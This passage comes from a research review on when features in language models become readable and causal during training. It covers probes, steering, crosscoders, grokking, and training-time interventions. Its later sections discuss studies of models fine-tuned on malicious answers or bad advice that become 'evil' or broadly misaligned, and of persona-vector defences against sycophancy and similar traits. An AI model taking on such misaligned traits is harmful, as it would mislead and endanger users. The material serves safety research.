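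Even the early rise mostly reflects how easily the words alone give the answer away. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on three other sets of sentence pairs and compared each with a classifier that used only word counts:

| Difference within each pair | Word-count classifier | Step at which the probe reaches 70% | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moral word ("betrayed" or "greeted") | 86% | 1,000 | 96% |
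| One adjective ("excellent" or "terrible" food) | 80% | 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning in context (bread for a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger) | 63% | 5,000 | 77% |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 59% | 6,000 | 77% |

The probe succeeds earlier on datasets that word counts separate better. We can therefore infer from the onset at step 1,000 when certain words became separable, but very little about morality.

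The third dataset allows a stricter test because its pairs come in four types that share almost no contrasting words. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three types and tested them on the fourth. Accuracy started at 55%, passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82% by step 9,000. In the fully trained model it was 85%, compared with 60% for word counts. The model comes to represent something about moral meaning in context, but the measured onset depends on the test. It is step 3,000 by this test and step 5,000 by ordinary probe accuracy on the same dataset.

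Maruyama and Pace describe a more extreme case in a LessWrong post on Olmo 3 7B, a later model in the same family. At 39 checkpoints, they computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful requests from one dataset and harmless requests from another. These directions already had an AUC of about 0.9 near initialisation, with almost random weights. Rewriting the test prompts in different vocabulary lowered the early scores to about 0.6–0.8. A truthfulness direction, computed from statements about cities, started much lower and improved gradually. How early a probe succeeds can therefore depend more on the dataset than on what the model has learned.

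Probe accuracy also cannot show further changes once it reaches its ceiling, so Reblitz-Richardson measured how much random noise the probe tolerated before its accuracy fell below 60%. This tolerance kept falling, from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. But when the noise was scaled to the typical size of each layer's activations, the tolerance changed little (13.8 and 15.0), so most of the apparent change came from the activations shrinking. Steering studies have the same problem, because if the activations change in size during training, a steering vector of fixed length is larger or smaller relative to them at each checkpoint.

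### Reading and steering in Pythia

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared the two curves in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The study used eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Its tasks were controlled contrasts between answers, some with distracting cues or a learned bias towards the wrong answer. Xun fixed the analysis plan in advance and measured three things:

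- Reading: the AUC of a logistic probe on the activations.
- Behaviour: the AUC of the model's own answer, scored as the designated answer token's score minus the highest score of any other token.
- Steering: how much adding the probe's direction, at length 1, changes that difference in scores. Xun compared the change with the effects of random directions of the same length and expressed it in standard deviations (z).

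The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000. The models' own answers improved much later. The results for the 12-billion-parameter model were:

| Step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the model's own answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Steering effect (z, rounded) | −0.1 | −2.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

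In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the steering effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions. Xun concludes that representations become readable before they become causal. The data show that features become readable early, but not that they become causal later. Steering had no significant effect in any of the six models even at the last checkpoint, so there is no lag to measure. Xun also reports that features became readable first in 11 of 11 cases, but these cases come from a group defined by having its milestones in the expected order.

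About two of the 48 results should exceed two standard deviations by chance, and five did. One was positive, for the largest model at step 8,000. The other four, all from the first 2,000 steps, were negative, meaning that adding the direction made the right answer less likely. This early negative effect may be real, since all 12 values at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are below zero.

The steering test could have missed a real effect. In the largest model, the typical size of the activations' component along the probe direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. A push of length 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical size at first and less than half of it at the end. The early push may have been large enough to disrupt the model, and the late one too small to show an effect. Janiak and colleagues also found that stable regions have sharper boundaries later in training,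 so a small push may stay inside such a region even if the model relies on the feature. Xun reports that the effects stayed flat at every strength tested, but does not list the strengths.

The measurement also became noisier as the models grew. The typical effect of a random direction was 0.004 in the smallest model and 0.033 in the largest. No steering effect in the study exceeded 0.016, so every effect in the two largest models was smaller than the noise. Under Xun's own rule, these results are unresolved, including the one significant positive effect.

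Xun also steered with probe weights, which in AxBench had worked less than half as well as the difference of means. The Pythia study needed a positive control, such as a difference-of-means vector that changes the answers at the final checkpoint. Without one, we cannot tell whether the feature had no effect on the models' answers or the method would have failed on any feature.

Xun's explanation is that later layers respond less and less to the direction, because the steering effect had fallen to about 0.1% of the component's size by the end. But this ratio also falls if the component grows while the later layers' response to it stays the same. Suppose the later layers always multiply the component by 0.002. A push of 1 then changes the score by 0.002 at every checkpoint. As the component grows from 0.038 to 2.16, the ratio falls from 5% to 0.1%, while the component's normal contribution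 to the score rises 57-fold.

Xun compared the contents of the checkpoint files in a widely copied version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and found that some files labelled as different checkpoints contained identical weights. Any curve measured across those files would have been flat regardless of what the model learned between checkpoints, so Xun switched to an intact version.

### Other measures of when a feature matters

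An earlier study, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025), did find an onset for steering in checkpoints of CrystalCoder, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Steering towards fear also began to work relatively early. The effects for sadness, surprise and disgust appeared later and were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could express anger in response to a prompt before steering could produce it.

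Reading and steering improved at about the same time in this model. Projections onto the anger vector looked like noise before 48% of training and became large in the upper layers after 68%. The contrast with Pythia may come from the reading method. Xun's probes used labels to find any direction that separated the classes, whereas She et al. took the first principal component of the differences between paired prompts. That component isolates anger only if anger is the largest source of variation in those differences. A labelled probe might have worked at much earlier checkpoints of the same model.

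The 68% figure also depends on the procedure. She and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint on chat data before steering it, and they used the same steering strength throughout. ChatGPT then rated the anger in each answer on a scale where the final model's steered answer counted as 10, so the ratings depend partly on the final model's style. On multiple-choice questions, which have an objective score, steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. The early drop in accuracy resembles Xun's negative results.

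Maruyama and Pace ran a different test, adding directions from six checkpoints to the finished chat model. Directions from about step 100,000 onwards changed the model's refusal rate fairly predictably, but the earliest directions did not, even after rescaling. This shows when a direction becomes useful for steering the final model, but not when the model started using harmfulness, because the early model may have used a direction that later training rotated.

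Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, asked how much of an activation the model needs. They studied seven models at eight checkpoints and six layers. At each, they split the activations into components, gave every component a weight between 0 and 1, and rebuilt the activations from the weighted components. A penalty on the total weight favoured discarding components. They learned separate weights for preserving the activation itself, the predictions of a linear readout and the predictions of the model's own later layers:

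| What the weights preserve | Share of the total weight kept | Error in the rebuilt activation | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Predictions of a linear readout | 83.4% | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Predictions of the later layers | 6.6% | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Replacing every activation with the average would give an error of 1. So the model's predictions barely changed even though the rebuilt activations explained almost none of the original variation. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both use the same measure of change in the predictions. The activation's error has different units, so the same penalty may be stricter or more lenient there. These results suggest that the model doesn't need much of the information a linear readout uses to make its next prediction, at least for the single token that Bernas and colleagues tested in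 each text.

However, the experiment does not answer the question in the paper's title, since Bernas and colleagues state that they do not estimate the first checkpoint at which a set of components becomes sufficient. They also found no common trend across models. At later checkpoints, the weighted activations changed the output more in the Pythia models but less in EuroBERT-210M, which was trained to fill in missing words.

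### Crosscoders and relative indirect effects

To follow a feature through training, researchers have to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. Separately trained sparse autoencoders make this difficult, because even two trained on the same activations can learn different columns. A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints. For each token, the encoder combines the activations h_c from all the checkpoints c into one set of coefficients, and a separate decoder rebuilds each activation:

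z = ReLU(sum over c of E_c h_c + b)

ĥ_c = D_c z + b_c

Training minimises

loss = sum over c of ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + sum over c and i of zᵢ‖d_c,i‖

where d_c,i is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. A feature has one coefficient but a different direction at each checkpoint, so it can rotate during training and still count as the same feature. The second term penalises long directions. If a feature does not help to rebuild the activations at some checkpoint, the crosscoder reduces the loss by shrinking its direction there towards zero.

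The length of the direction thus indicates when a feature is present. To estimate when it matters for a task, Bayazit and colleagues measure its indirect effect (IE), which is the change in

log P(wrong word) − log P(correct word)

when they set the feature's coefficient to zero. For a sentence beginning "The keys on the table", the correct word could be "are" and the wrong one "is". The relative indirect effect compares checkpoints:

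RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE_c| / sum of |IE| over all checkpoints

If removing a feature changes the log ratio by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 at three checkpoints, its relative indirect effects are also 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Bayazit and colleagues applied this to subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B after training on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Some of the features they found were:

| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
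|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy at agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion and then stayed flat, but the features with the largest effects kept changing, from particular words and endings to broader grammatical classes. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, detectors that worked across several languages replaced some that initially worked in one. A curve of task accuracy would not show either change.

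A relative indirect effect does not measure a feature's absolute importance. Effects of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.005 would give the same three values as the much larger effects above. Taking absolute values also hides whether a feature helped or harmed the prediction. Bayazit and colleagues approximated each effect from gradients for speed, but they checked the measure with ablations. Because the coefficients combine activations from all the checkpoints, the reconstruction of an early checkpoint can include distinctions that only the later model makes reliably.

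Still, crosscoders could measure a lag more directly than the steering studies do. Researchers could compare when a feature's direction gains length with when its indirect effect grows, without having to choose a steering strength or match features between separate dictionaries.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) also used crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* and found that most features begin to form around one point in training, while more complex ones appear later. They describe an early phase of statistical learning followed by a phase of feature learning, and connect how features evolve to performance on downstream tasks. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders in *The Birth of Knowledge* and reported clear thresholds for when categories of features emerge.

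### Co-occurrence in the training data

How often a model has seen two things together may matter more than how many steps it has trained for. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they looked for one affine map from the subject's activation in a middle layer to the final activation that produces the answer:

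final activation ≈ W × subject activation + b

They computed W by averaging the model's Jacobian over eight examples. To test the map, they edited the activation for "Miles Davis" to make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". They call the share of successful edits "causality".

Merullo and colleagues then counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training data. The logarithm of the average count had a correlation of 0.82 with causality. The correlations for the subject's own frequency and the answer's own frequency were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Causality averaged above 0.9 for relations whose co-occurrence count exceeded a threshold:

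| Model | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

Relations above the threshold were very likely to be nearly linear even at the first OLMo checkpoint tested, after 41 billion tokens. Rare relations could remain nonlinear to the end of training. Stars and their constellations appeared together about 21 times on average, and the final OLMo-7B reached a causality of 44% on this relation. It still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt contained examples. So the model could recall these facts reliably even though no single linear map worked for the whole relation.

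The first of those OLMo-7B checkpoints had trained for only 10,000 steps, so being early in training cannot by itself explain why steering failed in Pythia. But the comparison is uneven, because maps built from the Jacobian reflect how the output responds, unlike Xun's probe directions.

Frequency may not be the cause, since relations such as country-capital and star-constellation may also differ in regularity. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train models on data with altered frequencies.

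### Learning times in a linear network

A network simple enough to solve exactly shows one way in which stronger associations could produce earlier representations. It has one input x with variance 1, a hidden activation h = ax and an output bh. Gradient descent adjusts a and b to bring the output close to a target, and s is the strength of the association between the input and the target. If a and b start out equal, their product u = ab follows

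du/dt = 2u(s − u)

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)]

where u₀ is the starting value. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published exact solutions of this kind in 2013, including for networks with many inputs and outputs. Learning starts slowly because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are small. The time to reach half of the final value depends on depth, initial scale and the strength of the association:

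| Layers of weights | Starting product u₀ | Association s | Time to half of the final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1 | 9.1 |

The geometry of the data also matters. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs, "dog" and "cat", are each associated with their own label at strength 1 and with the other's label at 0.8. A two-layer linear network then learns the sum of the two inputs with strength 1.8 and their difference with strength 0.2. Starting from 0.001, these strengths reach half of their final values at times 2.1 and 13.2. For most of the time in between, the network's output barely distinguishes dogs from cats, because both inputs affect it mainly through one shared direction.

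This is consistent with Merullo and colleagues' results if frequent co-occurrence increases s. But the comparison is only an analogy, because transformers are nonlinear and the solution assumes a convenient starting point. It also doesn't explain why a nonlinear network would tend to represent features as linear directions, since every representation in a linear network is linear by construction.

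### What a time lag can show

The same small network shows a lag between when x becomes readable and when its causal effect is detected, although the two layers learn at the same rate. With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, both a and b start at about 0.03. A probe can recover x perfectly from h = ax at time zero because the network has no noise. Adding 1 to h changes the output by b, which grows from 0.03 to 1 during training. A test that can detect a change of 0.1 therefore first detects the effect at time 1.2, while one with a threshold of 0.5 first detects it at time 2.9. The output depends on h from the start, and the length of the lag depends on how sensitive the tests are.

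To reduce this problem, researchers can scale each push to the feature's normal range at that checkpoint and report the smallest effect they could have detected. They also need a vector that has been shown to work in the final model and a probe that generalises to new wording. Comparing several features under the same tests would help too. If one feature starts to affect the output 1,000 steps after it becomes readable and another takes 50,000, these delays are less likely to come from a steering test that is insensitive in general.

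A lag that remained after these checks would show that the feature was readable when the tested intervention had no effect. The model might still have used the feature then, through another direction or in a nonlinear format. The lag also would not show that the later behaviour developed from the early representation, because the model could have learned a second representation and used only that one. Testing this requires changing the early representation during training and observing whether the later behaviour changes.

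## Evidence from experiments that intervene in training

A feature can become readable from a model's activations shortly before a skill appears without helping the model learn that skill, because another change may have produced both. To test whether the feature helps, researchers suppress, add or constrain it during training, then compare the result with an otherwise identical run. They also need a run with an equally large intervention on something irrelevant, such as a random direction, because almost any interference can slow learning.

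Ablating a feature in a finished model does not show whether the model needed that feature to learn a skill. A network may need a feature early in training and later replace it, and ablating the feature at the end would then do no harm. A feature that played no part in learning the skill may also have become so entangled with other computations that removing it damages the skill.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

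*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to an attention pattern in BERT, not to a direction. During training, some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically connected words, such as "ugly" and "nests" in "ugly nests". This syntactic attention appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and grammatical accuracy jumped soon afterwards. Across random seeds, however, the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with the models' abilities.

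To test its role, they added a term to the training loss:

loss = masked-word loss + λ × sum of attention between grammatically connected words

A positive λ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative λ promotes it. They tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, so guessing scores 50%. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Syntactic attention | Masked-word loss | Grammar accuracy |
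|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing syntactic attention during training lowered BERT's grammar accuracy by seven points, which is good evidence that this attention helps the model learn grammar. Chen and colleagues' claim that it is necessary is too strong, because the suppressed model still scores well above chance. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities. Promoting syntactic attention did not improve grammar accuracy and made the loss much worse. They infer that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which would explain why brief suppression helped slightly, although this advantage faded in longer runs. Penalising attention between syntactically unconnected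 words would show how much of the damage from suppression comes from restricting attention in general.

### Directions from gradients and from weight updates

Xu studied directions in a model's weight space, not its activation space, using a small two-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. Models often "grok" such tasks, meaning they memorise the training examples first and answer new questions correctly only much later. To find which weight changes form features, Xu tracked centroids, the vectors that summarise how the output responds to the input. Xu nudged the attention weights along a candidate direction and compared the squared change in the centroids with that from a random nudge of the same size.

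Xu took two sets of candidate directions, one from the model's weight updates and one from the gradients of its loss. Each set contained the three main directions over 20 successive checkpoints. Updates and gradients differ because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales each entry of the gradient, averages over past steps and shrinks the weights. If a gradient has entries of 1 and 0.01 at every step, AdamW moves both weights by about the same amount. Training on several tasks at once widens the difference. If two tasks have gradients (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2), their sum is (0, 0.4), which is 79 degrees from both.

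Update directions changed the centroids up to 9 times as much as random directions for addition, and 3 to 4 times as much for three other operations. Gradient directions had a larger effect, with average peaks of 121 to 220 times the effect of random directions. In a model that learned all four operations together, update directions changed the centroids less than random directions did, while each task's own gradients reached 20 to 45 times the random effect.

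These ratios exaggerate the advantage of gradients. The gradient and the centroid are both built from the network's Jacobians, so a step along the gradient is almost certain to change the centroids. For addition, the ratio was highest (648) for the gradient at a single moment, and fell to 212 with 20 checkpoints and 140 with 40. Xu's single-score centroids can also differ sharply from the full ones. Midway through training, the cosine between their main directions was only 0.04.

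### Constraining updates to three directions

Xu then tested whether the model needs these directions to learn. At every step, the experiment either removed the three gradient directions from the attention weights' gradient or kept only those three. Control runs did the same with three random directions, redrawn at each step. The averages for three runs of addition were:

| Gradient passed to the optimiser | Steps until grokking |
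|---|---|
| Complete | 3,358 |
| Without the three gradient directions | 3,300 |
| Without three random directions | 3,358 |
| Only the three gradient directions | 1,525 |
| Only three random directions | 1,425 |

The gradient directions indicated feature formation much better than the update directions did, but the model learned just as quickly without them. Keeping only three directions made learning more than twice as fast, and random directions worked as well as the chosen ones. Xu concludes that the low rank of the constraint matters, rather than the particular directions. In BERT, by contrast, suppressing the feature had a lasting negative effect.

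The conclusion about directions is well supported for this small task, but the one about rank is less secure. The attention weights have 131,072 entries, and projecting a vector of that size onto three random directions keeps about 0.5% of its length on average. The attention weights therefore barely changed under the random constraint when Xu projected the finished update instead of the gradient, and the model grokked addition after 1,467 steps. Perhaps the attention layers need little training on this task and learning is faster when they change less. This explanation does not come from a published critique, and freezing the attention layers completely would test it.

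### Mixing activations during grokking

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, asked whether a model has to concentrate its activations in a few directions before it groks. They measured this concentration with

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d

where p_k is the share of the variance along the k-th principal component. H is 1 when all d components have equal variance and 0 when one has all of it. In ten runs of modular addition, H dropped before the model generalised, by 1,020 steps on average.

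To interfere with this process, they replaced each example's final-layer activation with 90% of itself plus 10% of another example's. This delayed grokking, which otherwise took an average of 14,360 steps, by about 5,000 steps. The delay was 8,304 steps when they also rescaled the weights to match their overall size in ordinary training. They call this evidence "interventional" rather than "causal" because mixing could also affect learning through the gradients or the optimiser.

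Simple algebra gives a further reason for their caution, although nobody seems to have published it. If the two activations are uncorrelated, mixing multiplies the variance in every direction by 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the shares p_k and H stay the same. Mixing therefore cannot stop the activations from concentrating directly, only by changing how the network learns, and slower learning could delay both the fall in H and the generalisation. Truong and colleagues also found that concentration is not sufficient for generalisation, since H fell to 0.15 in a network without attention that still had not generalised after 80,000 steps.

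### Variance and causal role

Measures based on variance can also miss features that a model uses. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output features they had chosen in advance. One network received 32 binary inputs and was trained to output the value of one input (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four others was odd (the hard feature). It learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Keeping only the top two principal components preserved the easy output, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

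The two features still had equivalent causal roles. Steering with the difference of means could flip the network's answer for either feature without changing its answer for the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller push. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 3 or −3, depending on the easy feature, and its second is 1 or −1, depending on the hard one. The easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance, but a network whose answers depend only on the sign of each coordinate uses both features equally. Flipping the hard feature takes a push of just over 1, compared with just over 3 for the easy one.

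Learning the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it, so training order explained part of the difference. The bias was not universal. In one set of image experiments, a common architecture represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn. Lampinen and colleagues tested the causal role only in the simple network.

### Adding a direction during fine-tuning

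Persona vectors are differences of means for character traits such as sycophancy. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, along with a way to stop a model from acquiring a trait by adding the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to shift along that direction itself to fit the data.

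Suppose fitting the training data requires a component of 3 along the vector v, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would raise the component to 3. If a researcher adds 2v during training, the model has to learn only the remaining 1. If the researcher adds 4v, training pushes the model's own component to −1, where it stays after the researcher stops adding the vector.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the method by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers. Another language model then rated how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. The rating was about 92 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33 when they added the evil vector at a strength of 2 during fine-tuning. Adding a random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction. After training, the model's projection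 onto the evil vector was lower than before fine-tuning, as in the example with 4v.

The method also blocks harmless learning. When the malicious answers were all in capitals, the defended model wrote about 51% of its text in capitals, against 99% for the undefended one. A strength of 9 reduced the evil rating to 2.8, but strengths of 3 or more already blocked the model from learning the capitals. The defence was weak against hallucination, where the rating fell only from 99 to 86. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that the original work did not test whether the method changes refusals of harmful requests.

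Grant and colleagues then changed the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer, without altering the activations. When they forced this component to reduce the trait, the trait rating after one epoch of malicious data was 0.5, compared with 90 in normal training. When they forced it to increase the trait, the rating was 98 even on harmless data. Random directions had no such effect. This is strong evidence that training pressure along the direction can create or prevent the trait, but the manipulation is drastic. Forcing the trait to increase also lowered the coherence of the answers from 89 to 31.

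### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) projects unwanted directions out of the activations while the model trains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the same kind of operation to study why fine-tuning on bad advice in one field can make a model misbehave in others.

Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, and used the differences in its activations to define a small "persona" subspace. After fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27.7% of the time. Projecting out the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension left it at 27.5%. Projecting out the persona subspace only after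 fine-tuning removed just a third or so of the misalignment. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for producing it later.

However, the protected model also failed to learn the narrow task, and the share of answers that followed the bad-advice training fell from 90% to zero. The intervention may therefore have prevented broad misalignment by preventing the model from learning to give bad advice at all. Nadaf notes that the two scores are not independent, because both come from the same alignment rating. The random control is also weak, since a few random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of the activation, and Nadaf did not test random directions that carried as much as the persona subspace.

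Subtracting a direction during training can increase the behavior it was meant to reduce. In work by Drake and Eberstadt that Nadaf describes, subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%, although each condition had only one run. The earlier example shows how this could happen. If the data require a component of 3 along v and the researcher subtracts 2v, the model has to learn a component of 5, which remains when the subtraction stops.

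### Features that do not help with the next token

Language models learn to predict the next token, yet they also represent properties that are irrelevant to it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the training gradient for a feature at a given position into three parts:

- Direct learning: the feature helps to predict the next token.
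- Pre-caching: later positions attend to this one, so their prediction errors also shape what it stores.
- Circuit sharing: the same weights operate at every position, so a feature that is useful elsewhere appears here too.

Rofin and colleagues tested this account by blocking parts of the gradient during training. In one task, the first half of each sequence was random and the second half repeated the most frequent tokens from the first. The running majority doesn't help predict the first half, but models trained normally still represented it there. To block pre-caching, the researchers stopped later errors from sending gradients back through attention. To block circuit sharing, they gave early and late positions separate weights. Probes were least accurate at detecting the running majority when both were blocked.

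In a model trained on Othello, the direct part helped the model represent squares that affected the next legal moves but had no clear effect on its representation of the others. The model still learned those other squares through the other two parts, though less reliably. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but hardly affected probes for parts of speech.

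This complicates tests of whether a model uses a feature. A pre-cached feature may have no effect on the next token but matter several tokens later, so a test that measures only the next token would miss that effect. A feature that arises through circuit sharing may be readable at a position where the model never uses it. The attribution method requires retraining the model, so Rofin and colleagues could only approximate the balance between direct learning and pre-caching in Gemma 2 near its finished weights.

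### Gradient flow, optimiser state and relearning

Interventions in training usually change more than the feature they target. Projecting a direction w out of an activation also removes the w component from the gradient passing back through it, so the intervention removes part of the earlier layers' learning signal as well as the feature. Nadaf tried to separate these effects by projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradient alone. Misalignment was 26.6% with this projection and 26.7% without it. But these runs trained fewer of the model's weight matrices than the activation experiment did, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the cause.

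The optimiser can itself produce an apparent effect in these experiments. In Xu's first version of the arithmetic experiment, removing the three chosen directions from AdamW's finished update appeared to make the model learn addition 1.21 times as fast. But AdamW still computed its running averages from the complete gradient, so information about the removed directions could influence later steps. The speed-up disappeared when Xu projected the directions out of the gradient before passing it to AdamW.

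A model may also learn the same behaviour in another way. When Grant and colleagues removed the gradient's component along the evil vector instead of forcing that component's sign, the rating was still 89.6, almost the same as without intervention. Nadaf tried to delete the persona subspace from a model's weights, but about 97% of a newly extracted subspace lay inside the one the edit was meant to clear. A failed suppression is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the feature.

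A feature's direction can change during training. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Probes separated reasoning questions from factual ones almost perfectly in both models, but the average cosine between the two models' probe directions was only 0.45. Projecting out the old direction would therefore leave 89% of the new one's length. Word frequencies alone separated the questions nearly as well, so the direction may represent vocabulary more than reasoning. Nabi also did not test whether either model uses it. Even so, researchers who suppress a fixed direction during training should re-estimate it at intervals and check whether the feature has become readable along a new one.
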